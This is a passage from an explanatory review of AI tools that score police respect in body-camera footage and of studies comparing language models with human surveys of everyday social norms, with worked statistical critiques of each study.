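A noisy score can still give an accurate average over many utterances. If the model's errors on different utterances were independent, the typical error in an average over *n* utterances would be 0.84/√*n*. For all 36,738 utterances that is about 0.004, much less than the racial gap of 0.05. The average officer has only 150 utterances from four stops, which gives an error of about 0.07, more than the gap. Errors within one stop are probably similar, because the same driver and situation affect every utterance. If all errors within a stop were identical, the typical error would be about 0.03 for the department's average and 0.42 for the officer's.

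More footage would reduce this kind of error, but not errors that recur. An officer who grew up saying "my man" as a friendly greeting loses points every time they say it. Such habits may roughly cancel out in a department's average, but they don't in that officer's own score. They also bias a comparison of racial groups unless they affect both groups' scores equally. Because the labels are factual, a low score isn't evidence that an officer broke a rule on courtesy.

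Individual scores are better used to help supervisors choose which recordings to watch. Camp takes this view of the New York work in the University of Michigan's *AI analysis of NYPD body camera footage*, saying the work is meant to focus human judgement, not replace it.

### Trials of automated review

Companies already sell software that grades individual officers. Truleo's software analyses body camera recordings and rates officers' professionalism. Its co-founder said in NPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) that officers study their results like athletes watching last night's game. NPR asked whether officers would simply learn to please the software. Seattle's police department cancelled its contract with Truleo in early 2023, amid complaints that the software was spying on officers.

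Researchers have tested this kind of review in randomised trials, where some officers go without the software during the same months. This avoids the main weakness of the Oakland training study. One pair took place in Aurora, Colorado, and Richland County, South Carolina. The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* reported from an early summary that profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 Aurora officers over six months. That number is hard to interpret because, according to *Unprofessionalism declined when Colo. PD used AI to review bodycams*, the summary didn't report whether the control group changed too. By then, Aurora had let its $250,000 contract lapse.

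The full results, from 2026, were positive but mixed. In the department under a consent decree (a court-enforced reform agreement), substandard conduct fell significantly. In the agency without outside oversight, officers behaved highly professionally more often. The trials are good evidence that officers change how they speak when they know software reviews every recording.

It is less clear that the public gets better treatment. When the software that gives officers feedback also measures the outcome, officers can improve their results by avoiding the words it penalises. Arnold Ventures' *A process and outcome evaluation of automated body worn camera review technology* describes a trial in Arizona with better outcome measures. The trial compares officers on Truleo's ratings and on activity such as stops and citations. It also measures complaints and the use of force, which are harder to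 change with a few polite phrases.

Another way to test the software is to compare its results with human judgments. *Artificial intelligence in police research* applied an AI program to footage that human observers had already coded, from an earlier trial of de-escalation training. All five of the program's measures correlated with at least some of the observers' coding. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo, recommends independent testing of the benefits that such companies claim. The Oakland team published its code and trained models, so anyone can see how much the word "bro" lowers an officer's respect score. According to Scientific American, Camp and some other academics are wary of commercial tools because users generally can't inspect how they work.

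### Errors in reading the footage

The Oakland scores are based on transcripts that people typed while watching the video. Software that reviews every recording has to produce its own transcripts, and mistakes in them affect the scores. AI transcription of body camera footage often attributes speech to the wrong person, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (2026). If a driver says "bro" and the software assigns the word to the officer, the officer's score drops.

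Video could in principle supply what a transcript leaves out. "Drive safe, please" means something different when the driver has just spent ten minutes in handcuffs. But Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that, in a quarter of cases, models couldn't identify basic details such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun. Gupta, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *BodyCam-VQA*, likewise found that models that interpret images and text often overlook important evidence and subtleties in how officers and suspects interact. Several of these researchers work at Axon, which makes body cameras, so the criticism comes partly from within the industry.

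When an event is rare, a model that is wrong a quarter of the time raises mostly false alarms. Suppose an officer draws a gun in 20 out of 1,000 recordings, and the model has that error rate both when a gun is drawn and when none is. It will find 15 of the 20 and wrongly report a gun in 245 of the other 980. A supervisor who watched all 260 flagged recordings would see a drawn gun in 15, and would not be sent the five that the model missed.

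## Predicting how different groups judge respect in Los Angeles traffic stops

The Oakland score averages the opinions of 70 raters into one standard of respect. Researchers in Los Angeles instead recorded who gave each rating, then trained a language model to predict how a particular kind of person would judge a stop and what reasons that person would give. *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) describes the data and the model.

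Their work is part of the Everyday Respect Project, led by researchers at the University of Southern California (USC). According to Scientific American, the Oakland findings inspired the board that oversees the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) to ask USC for help with the department's recordings.

### The stops and the people who rated them

The data set covers 1,008 traffic stops, which lasted 15 minutes on average. *Studying Officer-Driver Interactions Using Bodyworn Camera Footage & AI* (2025), a presentation by the Everyday Respect Project to the police board, reports that the team selected stops at random but that half involved a search. The sample is therefore tenser than an ordinary day's stops. Officers handcuffed someone in about 35% of the records and pointed a gun at someone in about 3%.

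The annotators watched the footage at LAPD headquarters, because the raw recordings could not leave the building. They belonged to three groups:

- **Police-affiliated** annotators had a connection to law enforcement, either their own or a family member's.
- **Justice-system-impacted** annotators are people whom the paper also describes as formerly incarcerated.
- **Non-affiliated** annotators were Los Angeles residents with neither connection.

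Each annotator answered the question "Does the primary officer act respectfully towards the driver?" on a scale from 1 (very disrespectful) to 5 (very respectful). They then answered the same question about the driver's conduct towards the officer, and wrote a rationale for each rating. The ratings are factual labels, as in Oakland.

To check that the rationales reflected the ratings, Golazizian and colleagues hid words such as "respectful" and had five language models guess each rating from the remaining text. The models were right about 60% of the time. The best model's guesses for ratings of officers were off by 0.40 points on average, and when it was wrong, it usually chose a neighbouring value. The rationales therefore capture much, but not all, of what went into a rating.

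### Group membership, age, gender and race

The researchers next used a regression to find out which facts about an annotator predicted the ratings. It controlled for how the annotators perceived the officer and driver, including their race, gender, accent, clothing and car. This table compares two of the groups with non-affiliated residents, in points on the five-point scale:

| Annotators | Ratings of officers (95% confidence interval) | Ratings of drivers (95% confidence interval) |
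|---|---|---|
| Justice-system-impacted | +0.55 (0.21 to 0.90) | +0.17 (−0.46 to 0.81) |
| Police-affiliated | +0.53 (0.14 to 0.91) | +0.84 (0.20 to 1.47) |

The annotators' age, gender and race had no significant effect. This fits the weak demographic effects Maurer and colleagues found in ratings of harmful language. But 27 annotators are too few to rule out moderate effects of race or age.

Golazizian and colleagues highlight a surprising result that they call an inverse pattern. Formerly incarcerated people rated officers as more respectful than other residents did, and former officers did the same for drivers. This description omits that the police-affiliated group also rated officers higher, by about as much as the formerly incarcerated annotators did. More simply, police-affiliated annotators gave everyone higher ratings, and residents with neither connection judged officers most strictly.

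Some of the control variables had large effects. Officers whom annotators heard as having a foreign accent scored 1.36 points lower, and drivers who dealt with such officers scored 1.51 points lower. Officers also scored lower when the driver had a foreign accent (by 0.34) and higher when the driver was a woman (by 0.28) or short (by 0.40). The researchers tested many such traits, so a few of the smaller effects may be due to chance.

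The accent effects could mean that these stops went worse, or that annotators hear accented speech as rude. The regression can't separate the two. If annotators have this prejudice, the Los Angeles model could learn it only through unusual grammar or word choice, because it uses transcripts, which mostly hide accents. A later version that uses audio could learn it from the accent itself.

### How the researchers built the rubric

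To compare rationales, the researchers needed a list of the things people mention when they explain a judgement of respect. They call this list a rubric. One of its three sources is research on procedural justice, which stresses explanations, neutral treatment and a chance to speak.

*A Multi-Perspective Machine Learning Approach to Evaluate Police-Driver Interaction in Los Angeles* (Graham, Brown and colleagues, 2024) also draws on fieldwork and police training. The team conducted surveys, interviews and focus groups with residents and community organisations. They also interviewed current and former officers, read the LAPD's training materials and attended traffic-stop training at the police academy.

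The rubric for officers has four parts:

| Part | Respectful elements include | Disrespectful elements include |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | Warmth, empathy, an apology or thanks | Insults or bias, needless escalation, wasting the driver's time |
| Professional | A greeting, an introduction, composure | Opening with an order, sarcasm or slang |
| Communicative | Explaining the stop, asking for the driver's side, saying when the driver may leave | Interrupting, giving no explanation |
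| Context | None | None |

The context part covers circumstances, such as threats, hidden hands or loud traffic, that may explain a rating but are not themselves respectful or disrespectful. It has six elements, and the part on the officer's conduct has 29.

A language model reads each rationale and answers yes or no for every element. If an annotator writes that the officer "was not empathetic", the model answers yes for lack of empathy. If the annotator doesn't mention empathy, it answers no for both empathy and lack of empathy. The answers therefore record only what the annotator thought worth mentioning, which may be a small part of what happened.

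The rubric for drivers lists ignoring an officer's questions as disrespectful and openly admitting to being on probation as an example of respectful honesty. This norm is more debatable, because people in the United States may decline to answer most police questions, and a lawyer might well advise them to. A driver who calmly declines is exercising a right, but an annotator's remark about it would go on the list as a sign of disrespect.

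### Scoring one explanation

Suppose an annotator writes, "The officer said hello and explained the stop, but kept cutting the driver off." The list for this rationale is greeting, explanation and interrupting. The model, prompted to answer as this annotator, generates, "The officer greeted the driver warmly, used professional language and explained the stop." Its list is greeting, warmth, professional language and explanation. The two lists share greeting and explanation.

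Precision is the share of the model's elements that the annotator also mentioned, and recall is the share of the annotator's elements that the model found. F1 combines them:

precision = 2/4 = 0.50

recall = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67) ≈ 0.57

Every element counts equally, so missing the interruptions lowers the model's score no more than missing the greeting would, even if the annotator gave the officer a 2 because of the interruptions.

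For the ratings themselves, the researchers use the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual ratings. If the model predicts 4 and 3 for two stops that the annotator rated 2 and 3, the error is (2 + 0)/2 = 1.

### From prompts to preference training

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with seven billion weights. At first they changed only the prompt and not the weights. In one example, they told the model that it was a 28-year-old Black woman with a connection to law enforcement, personally or through her family, and asked it to rate the officer and explain its rating in up to three sentences.

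The researchers tried prompts that gave only the annotator's group, prompts that added the annotator's age, race and gender, and prompts that also described the officer or driver. The second type worked best, so they kept it. But without training, the model did poorly on both ratings and rationales.

The next stage was supervised fine-tuning on the annotators' own answers. The researchers used 80% of the stops for training, 10% for choosing between versions of the model and 10%, or about 100 stops, for the final test. For a transcript *x<sub>i</sub>* and an annotator with background *a<sub>j</sub>*, the model learns to produce that person's rating *r<sub>ij</sub>* and rationale *ρ<sub>ij</sub>* by minimising

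−Σ log *p*(*r<sub>ij</sub>*, *ρ<sub>ij</sub>* | *x<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>j</sub>*).

This is annotator-conditioned prediction with a written explanation added to the label.

Last came preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one better (*y*<sup>+</sup>) and one worse (*y*<sup>−</sup>). The researchers used a method called Direct Preference Optimization, which minimises

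−log σ(*β* [log(*p*(*y*<sup>+</sup>)/*p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sup>+</sup>)) − log(*p*(*y*<sup>−</sup>)/*p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sup>−</sup>))]).

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), and the researchers set *β* to 0.1. When training starts, *p* equals *p*<sub>0</sub>, so the bracketed term is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the bracketed term becomes log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to about 0.626. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens.

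The researchers compared two ways of pairing better and worse answers to train the model. In one, the better answer is the annotator's own and the worse answer is another annotator's response to the same stop. This teaches the model to distinguish between people's views. But when two annotators give the same rating for the same reasons, this method still treats one answer as worse, so the model can learn little from the pair except how their wording differs.

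The other method uses the rubric. The better answer is an annotator's rationale or one of three paraphrases of it by a larger language model. The worse answer is a model's rationale. It qualifies if its precision or recall is below 0.5, or if it mentions warmth or empathy that the annotator didn't. The two answers must also differ by at least 0.2 in F1. The example about the officer who kept interrupting would qualify, because the model added the word "warmly". The check on warmth and empathy was included because language models tended to write vague and overly positive explanations. This method produced 10,612 pairs.

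### Rating errors and rationale scores

Fine-tuning on the annotators' answers brought most of the improvement. Preference training with the rubric then raised the overall F1 from 65.3% to 67.4% for rationales about officers and from 68.1% to 69.9% for those about drivers. The overall rating errors stayed about the same. The results for officers varied by group:

| Annotators | Rating error after fine-tuning | Rating error after rubric-based preference training | Rationale F1, before and after preference training |
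|---|---|---|---|
| Justice-system-impacted | 0.35 | No lower | 78.0% → 80.4% |
| Police-affiliated | 0.74 | 0.70 | 60.0% → 60.8% |
| Non-affiliated | 0.57 | 0.64 | 64.0% → 66.4% |

For non-affiliated residents, preference training, the last stage of the procedure, made the predicted ratings of officers about 12% less accurate but improved the explanations. The paper's abstract reports better ratings and explanations for all three groups, which fairly describes the whole procedure compared with prompting alone, but not this last stage.

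The format of the answers may help explain this. The model writes the rating before the rationale, so a better rationale can't influence the rating. The researchers also chose the worse answers in the rubric pairs for their faulty rationales, not for their ratings. Asking for the rationale first would be an easy variation to test.

The results for drivers were somewhat better. For justice-system-impacted annotators, preference training with the rubric raised F1 by 3.5 points to 73.2%, with a rating error of 0.40. For police-affiliated annotators, the pairs made from other people's answers worked best, raising F1 from 73% to 76% and reducing the rating error from 0.50 to 0.46. For non-affiliated residents, rubric-based training improved on fine-tuning for both ratings and rationales, but the rationales were no better than those from a prompt alone.

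Golazizian and colleagues conclude that preference training improved results most for justice-system-impacted annotators, followed by police-affiliated ones. That order doesn't hold for rationales about officers, where F1 rose by 2.4 points for both justice-system-impacted and non-affiliated annotators but by only 0.8 for police-affiliated ones. The test had about 100 stops, so differences this small could easily depend on which stops were included. The same rubric was also used to help select the training pairs and to grade the results, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to mention the elements in the rubric.

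The low rating error of 0.35 for justice-system-impacted people could reflect steady rating habits, which are easy to predict, rather than a model that best captures how they judge respect. If someone gives 70% of officers a 4 and the rest a 3 or a 5, a program that always answered 4, without reading anything, would have an error of 0.30. A group with fewer people also gives the model fewer habits to learn.

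### Two people and a community

Only two of the 27 annotators were justice-system-impacted. The model's predictions about that group, and the finding that formerly incarcerated people rate officers more favourably, come entirely from these two people.

The published confidence interval for that finding implies a standard error of about 0.18 points. An average over two people can be that precise only if how generously a group's members rate varies with a standard deviation of at most 0.18 × √2, or about 0.25 points. If the standard deviation were 0.5, which is plausible on a five-point scale, the standard error would be at least 0.35. A difference of 0.55 could then be due to which two people took the job.

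These two may also be unusual. The researchers advertised the jobs publicly and paid between $17.28 and $30 an hour, but the work meant watching police videos inside police headquarters. People whom officers had treated badly might not have applied, so the favourable ratings may not reflect a general tendency among formerly incarcerated people.

The test can't show whether the model learned how groups judge respect or only how two individual annotators do, because the researchers split the data by stop and not by annotator. The same two people supplied answers for both training and testing, and the prompt included each annotator's age, race and gender, which is probably enough to tell them apart. A model that had only memorised that one was lenient and the other cared about greetings would do well on the test.

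A better test would leave some annotators out of the training data and then predict their ratings from their group. Researchers could try this with the existing data for the police-affiliated and non-affiliated groups. The justice-system-impacted group has only two annotators, so researchers would need to recruit more first.

Golazizian and colleagues warn against treating the groups as fixed. They describe group membership as a rough stand-in for experience, say that people within a group differ substantially, and acknowledge that a model like theirs can reinforce stereotypes. They also say that more kinds of annotators would help. The paper still presents the model as a way for police to understand "diverse community expectations". That claim is too strong for the group with two members, and for now the model is better described as a predictor of 27 people's judgements.

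### The case against a single correct rating

Graham and colleagues argue that researchers should stop assigning a single correct label to judgements such as respect, because doing so treats real differences between annotators as noise. They add that supposedly neutral standards have usually been set by whoever had power. Police departments buy the software and control the recordings, so a company has good reason to build what departments want and little reason to consult drivers.

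The argument is persuasive for the ratings of respect, but it doesn't cover everything the project measures. Annotators also recorded 73 possible actions by officers and 46 by drivers. Whether an officer gave a reason for the stop has a right answer, and most disagreement about it will come from inattention or poor sound. The project treats these items as objective and considers multiple perspectives only for subjective ones. Some items fall in between. For example, annotators noted when an officer implied that a driver didn't belong in the neighbourhood. Community members saw this as a central concern, but it can also be a legitimate investigative question.

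The police also still control the evidence, and Graham and colleagues acknowledge that this gives departments close to a veto over research. The agreement with the LAPD prevents the team from releasing raw video, audio or unredacted transcripts. According to the Everyday Respect Project, the annotation software is open source and the annotator training materials are public. Other researchers could therefore repeat the procedure with another department's footage, but they can't watch the Los Angeles stops to check whether they agree with the ratings.

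The model is also limited to transcripts of stops that the annotators saw and heard. If an annotator gives an officer a 2 for a sneer, nothing in the transcript explains the rating. Some of the model's errors must come from this missing information, which preference training cannot recover. Golazizian and colleagues plan to add audio and video, although video will probably bring errors like those Princeton Engineering reported. They also caution that a rubric designed for traffic stops may not suit other encounters, such as a call to someone's home, or other institutions.

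### Early findings and the people who might use the scores

The human ratings have already produced results without AI. In December 2025, the team told the police board that both officers and drivers were less respectful in stops with searches. Annotators recorded verbal attacks or insults by officers in 26 stops and by drivers in 52, out of nearly 900 stops in each case.

In stops without searches, officers treated Black drivers with more respect than Hispanic drivers, and drivers who looked wealthier with more respect than those who looked poorer, according to LAist's *A USC program uses AI to analyze LAPD traffic stops*. The team found no significant difference between White and non-White drivers in those stops, and none by race or wealth in stops with searches. The comparison by race used only 66 White drivers in stops without searches and 17 in stops with them. A gap as small as Oakland's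 would be very hard to detect in samples of that size, so these results don't necessarily contradict the Oakland ones.

The human work took 13,000 hours, or about 13 hours per stop. LAPD officers make roughly a thousand stops a day, too many for people to review in this much detail. The project therefore plans to run its models on about 30,000 stops, study what makes encounters escalate or calm down, and release the tools to the public. The team expected to spend the first half of 2026 improving the models, then present new findings and release the models. When Golazizian and colleagues' paper appeared in July 2026, the Everyday Respect Project's website still described the larger analysis and the release as future plans.

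It is unclear who will use the scores. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD to use AI to analyze body cam videos* (2023) reported that, when the LAPD announced the study, a commander said the findings would help train officers and "promote accountability". More recently, a captain told the board that the department looked forward to using the research, but the LAPD has not committed to using the model and did not answer LAist's questions about it. The tools will be free for any department. Other departments have shown interest, and the team may work with the police in Rochester, New York, on a trial of ways to calm tense situations.

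Researchers can compare average respect across thousands of stops without knowing any officer's name. Key, in *How researchers are learning what makes police stops feel respectful*, says that the study identifies neither officers nor drivers, and the team told the board that it doesn't aim to evaluate any single stop. But Benjamin Graham, who coordinates the project, told LAist that departments could use such a tool to find respectful officers for promotions or training posts. This would require scores for named officers and go further than Golazizian and colleagues, who in their paper favour analysis with human involvement over automated decisions.

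A department that used the scores for promotions would also have to decide whose predicted ratings count. Suppose the model predicts that police-affiliated annotators would give one officer an average of 4.2 and another 3.9, while non-affiliated residents would give them 3.3 and 3.7. The two groups' predicted ratings rank the officers in opposite order. If the department weights the groups equally, the averages are 3.75 and 3.80, and the second officer ranks higher by much less than the model's typical error on a single stop.

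## Comparing language models with human surveys of everyday norms

The Los Angeles model learned from 27 people who rated police stops for that purpose. General-purpose language models such as GPT-5 can also predict to some extent what people find acceptable, but they learned this from ordinary text. To test their accuracy, researchers give the models survey questions and compare their answers with people's.

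### 555 everyday scenarios

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used ratings of 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or playing cards in church. The scenarios combined each of 37 behaviours with each of 15 situations. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers treated each scenario's average rating as the American norm, which is an injunctive norm because the ratings measure approval.

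They asked GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI has since retired, to estimate each average. They asked five times per scenario and averaged the answers. For every participant, they measured how far that person's own ratings were from the averages. GPT-4.5 came closer than all 555 people, and three later models came closer than nearly all of them:

| Model | Average error, in points | People with a larger error | The same, using whole-number estimates |
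|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because participants could only answer in whole numbers.

### Opinions scored as errors

The people and the models had different tasks. Participants gave their own view of each scenario, while the models estimated what participants would say on average. We can write person *j*'s rating of scenario *i* as

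*r<sub>ij</sub>* = *μ<sub>i</sub>* + *d<sub>ij</sub>*,

where *μ<sub>i</sub>* is the average rating and *d<sub>ij</sub>* is that person's deviation from it. The test counts the size of *d<sub>ij</sub>* as the person's error. A model has no opinion of its own to report here, so its only error is its mistake about *μ<sub>i</sub>*.

Suppose five people rate the acceptability of eating on a bus as 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, for an average of 5. The person who answered 8 has an error of 3, even if they know that most people are less tolerant. The five errors average 1.6. A model that estimates the average as 5.7 has an error of 0.7 and beats four of the five. The person who answered 5 beats the model on this scenario, but to beat it overall, their opinions would need to be close to the average across 50 scenarios.

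The published figures suggest that real deviations are about this large. The averages had a typical standard error of 0.32, with roughly 40 ratings each. This implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, the typical distance from the average would be about 1.6 points. Someone who knew every average exactly but gave their own opinion would score much worse than GPT-4.5.

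In the blog post *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), Olle Häggström describes the test as rigged in favour of humans, because what people typically say defines the right answers. The test does favour people as a group, but it is rigged against each individual.

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ, but argue that people rating appropriateness mostly report a norm they perceive, not a personal preference. On that view, the deviation is a real mistake about the norm. The deviation probably reflects both mistakes about the norm and personal preferences, and we can't separate the two using the ratings. The Oregon landlords show how far a group's views can differ from its members' guesses about each other.

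A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), removed this difference by asking 320 people to estimate the averages for the same 555 scenarios. Six language models still clearly outperformed the average person, so the wording of the task doesn't fully explain their advantage. Many people gave extreme right-or-wrong answers even when asked for an average.

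*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* treats language models as aggregators of opinion, assuming that a model is more likely to accept a statement if more people endorse it in the training text. Language models should therefore be well suited to estimating survey averages.

### Shared mistakes and hybrid estimates

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. All four models in the 2025 study overestimated how acceptable Americans find kissing at the movies, by 1.5 to 3 points, and underestimated how acceptable they find mumbling there, by 2 to 3 points. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models overrated kissing because films and books often show it in cinemas, and underrated mumbling because their estimates failed to reflect that it is the considerate way to talk during a film. Three of the four also underestimated the acceptability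 of reading in church, perhaps because their estimates left out hymns and scripture. These explanations are guesses. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlations between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged 0.49.

Correlated errors limit the benefit of asking several models. If *n* equally accurate models have errors that correlate at *ρ*, the typical error of their average is

√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

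times that of a single model. With *ρ* = 0.49, four models bring the error down to 79% of its original size, and even an unlimited number would only bring it down to 70%. If people's errors were completely independent, averaging 100 people would reduce the error to 10%.

The follow-up found that averaging people's estimates greatly improved accuracy because individuals made different errors, while averaging the models' estimates helped little. Combining estimates from people and models worked substantially better than using either alone. For example, if a pool of people and a pool of models each had a typical error of 0.6 and their errors were unrelated, the average of the two would have an error of 0.6/√2, or about 0.42. A developer who wants to check a model's estimate of a norm should therefore ask a few dozen people before asking another model.

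### Who reacts to a violation

How people react to an inappropriate act depends on more than how inappropriate it is. Rai, Kuang, Bicchieri and colleagues studied these reactions in *Beyond Right and Wrong*. Their data set, NormReact, contains 450 norm violations adapted from Social Chemistry, such as a man wearing his friend's and brother's underwear. The researchers had 871 raters judge three violations each and gave the same questions to six models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three smaller models with public weights.

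The questions covered what an observer *would* do and what the observer *should* do. The options were doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person verbally or physically, informing an authority, staying away, praising and celebrating. Raters answered separately for three kinds of observer, and their expectations depended heavily on how close the observer was to the violator:

| Observer | Does nothing | Confronts the violator |
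|---|---|---|
| Family member or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Coworker, acquaintance or distant friend | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

People expected anger, contempt or disgust more often from strangers (65%) than from family and close friends (47%). They apparently thought strangers would disapprove but had less standing to interfere.

The models predicted more punishment than people did, including too much gossip and verbal confrontation. The models with public weights overestimated gossip among coworkers and acquaintances by up to 66% and predicted too much anger and disgust. The commercial models predicted too much contempt from everyone except family and close friends. When the question changed from what observers would do to what they should do, the models' answers shifted from gossip towards confrontation. People thought that observers would gossip but shouldn't, and they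 preferred restraint in both cases.

The models' answers also varied less than people's, but this alone is unlikely to explain their harshness, because a model that always chose the most common human answer would overpredict inaction by strangers rather than punishment. The commercial models and one of the others did move towards "do nothing" when predicting what strangers would do, so they had learned part of the human pattern.

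The researchers also measured how well the models predicted whether an observer would impose any sanction, and the F1 scores fell sharply as social distance grew. This drop is weaker evidence of a bias than the excess of gossip and confrontation, because F1 tends to fall when the event being predicted becomes rarer. A program that always predicts a sanction has an F1 of 0.88 (2 × 0.78/1.78) if sanctions occur in 78% of cases, but only 0.57 if they occur in 40%.

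NormReact records how Americans expect observers to react to norm violations, not how observers did react. The researchers note that people tend to overestimate how much others enforce norms. If that happened here, the models are even further from real behaviour than from the survey answers. Only about six people rated each violation, and their agreement was moderate.

### Judging the act and predicting the reaction

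These studies test different knowledge from the 555-scenario studies, where models estimated norms better than almost anyone, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. In NormReact, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the violations about as inappropriate and as wrong as people did, but predicted too much punishment. This is evidence that a model can know how people judge a violation without knowing how they would respond to it.

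Suppose 80% of people disapprove of an act. Among those who disapprove, 70% of close friends feel entitled to object, but only 20% of strangers do. The chance of an objection is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% for a close friend and 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% for a stranger. A model that reproduces the 80% exactly but leaves out entitlement will greatly overestimate how often strangers object.

The models' answers fit this account. People thought a sanction was gradually more likely the more strongly they expected an observer to feel about a violation. Several models rated a sanction as almost certain even at moderate levels of emotion. In Bicchieri's terms, a model can correctly predict a group's normative expectations but not who may back them with sanctions.

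Other differences between the studies may contribute. Strimling and colleagues told the models to estimate an average for the United States, while the NormReact team gave them the survey questions without asking them to represent any particular population. The NormReact team suggests that the training text contains more moral outrage than everyday restraint, which is plausible because people seldom write about seeing something rude and ignoring it. The team also suggests that later training rewards decisive answers and that safety policies encourage condemnation, but it tested none of these causes. The harshness it found differs from the kind that factual labels produced, which concerned whether someone had broken a rule.

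A model could correctly estimate that most people dislike an officer calling a driver "bro", but wrongly predict that a passer-by would step in. Users who ask a chatbot how friends will react to a mistake may similarly expect more anger than their friends will show. Nobody has shown that it is happening, but the researchers worry that many such answers could create a new form of pluralistic ignorance, in which people come to believe that their community is more punitive than it is.

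### Ninety societies

Both lines of research used American norms. Eriksson, Strimling and a large international team compared 90 societies by surveying 25,422 people for *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025). Participants rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

People around the world largely agreed on everyday norms, which differed much more between situations, such as a funeral and a party, than between societies. In societies where people gave more weight to care and liberty than to loyalty and purity, they were more permissive overall and more tolerant of vulgar behaviour, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. Most participants were students and the samples weren't nationally representative, but participants' values matched those in representative surveys fairly well.

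Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate these ratings for each society. Within a typical society, the models' estimates correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87. A model could achieve much of this correlation by knowing only how people everywhere judge behaviours such as shouting at a funeral.

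The models did much worse at estimating how societies differ. Their estimates varied less than half as much across societies as the real norms did. For a given scenario, their estimates for the 90 societies correlated with the survey at only 0.23 to 0.33 on average. They were better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in such behaviour, and close to useless on talking and on reading a newspaper. Asking in local languages helped a little overall, but none of the models reproduced the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic.

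GPT-5 also did less well against individuals than it had in the American study, where it beat 99% of the people who rated the 555 scenarios. In the 90 societies, it beat 55% of participants on average, ranging from 5% in one society to 94% in another. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of 82%. The studies used different scenarios and scales, but both favoured the models because they scored people's own opinions against an average.

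All four models also rated behaviour as less acceptable on average than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points, so their harshness may not be limited to predictions of punishment.

When the question named no society, three of the models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. The fourth model's answers were slightly closer to its estimates for Australia. These answers weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. A user in Lagos who doesn't mention Nigeria may therefore get answers close to the model's estimates for the United States.

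### Twenty years of change

Norms also change, while a model's weights stay fixed until someone trains it again. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compares the new ratings with a survey from 2000 to 2003. These were the largest changes across 22 societies:

| Behaviour | Average change, in points | Societies where it became more acceptable |
|---|---|---|
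| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95.5% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86.4% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 13.6% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18.2% |

The article's title overstates the overall change. Adjusted for age, gender and the concerns each behaviour raises, ratings rose by only 0.03 points on a scale that spans 5 points. The changes for particular behaviours were larger and highly consistent across societies.

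At this pace, a model that is a few years out of date should lose little accuracy. If crying became more acceptable at a steady rate, its rating would rise by about 0.14 points in five years, much less than the four models' average errors within a society, which were between 0.68 and 0.93. But with only two surveys, nobody knows whether the change was steady. An outdated model would lose more accuracy on a norm that shifts quickly, for example because of a new device.

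Training text also mixes decades, so a model may learn what people think of crying at work from both a 1985 novel and a forum post from last year without distinguishing the two periods. Eriksson and colleagues tested this by asking models to estimate present norms and those of twenty years earlier. The models got the direction of change right for 46 to 65% of scenarios, while always guessing "more acceptable" would have been right for 56%. Once the researchers left out the headphones scenarios, only Gemini's estimates had a clear positive correlation with the measured changes. The two surveys used different samples, so the comparison is imperfect.

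A model that can't correctly identify how norms have changed is unreliable for predicting how they will change. If a norm matters to a particular use, developers would do better to collect new ratings than to rely on what the model learned in training.

### Advice on real dilemmas

Häggström points out that knowing social norms is different from being inclined to follow them. A model could estimate every survey average correctly and still give advice that most people would find rude. To test for this, researchers have to look at what a model recommends when nobody has asked it about norms.

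*Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme in which a panel, usually of three guests, advises listeners. In one, a woman's partner goes for walks with his ex-girlfriend but mentions it only when asked. The researchers gave each model the dilemmas, each with a question such as "What should I do?", and let it answer freely.

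Other language models then listed the suggestions in the model's answer and in the panel's discussion, noted whether each suggestion was for or against an action, and matched suggestions about the same action. If *A* is the number of matches where both sides take the same position and *C* is the number where they take opposite positions, the two measures are:

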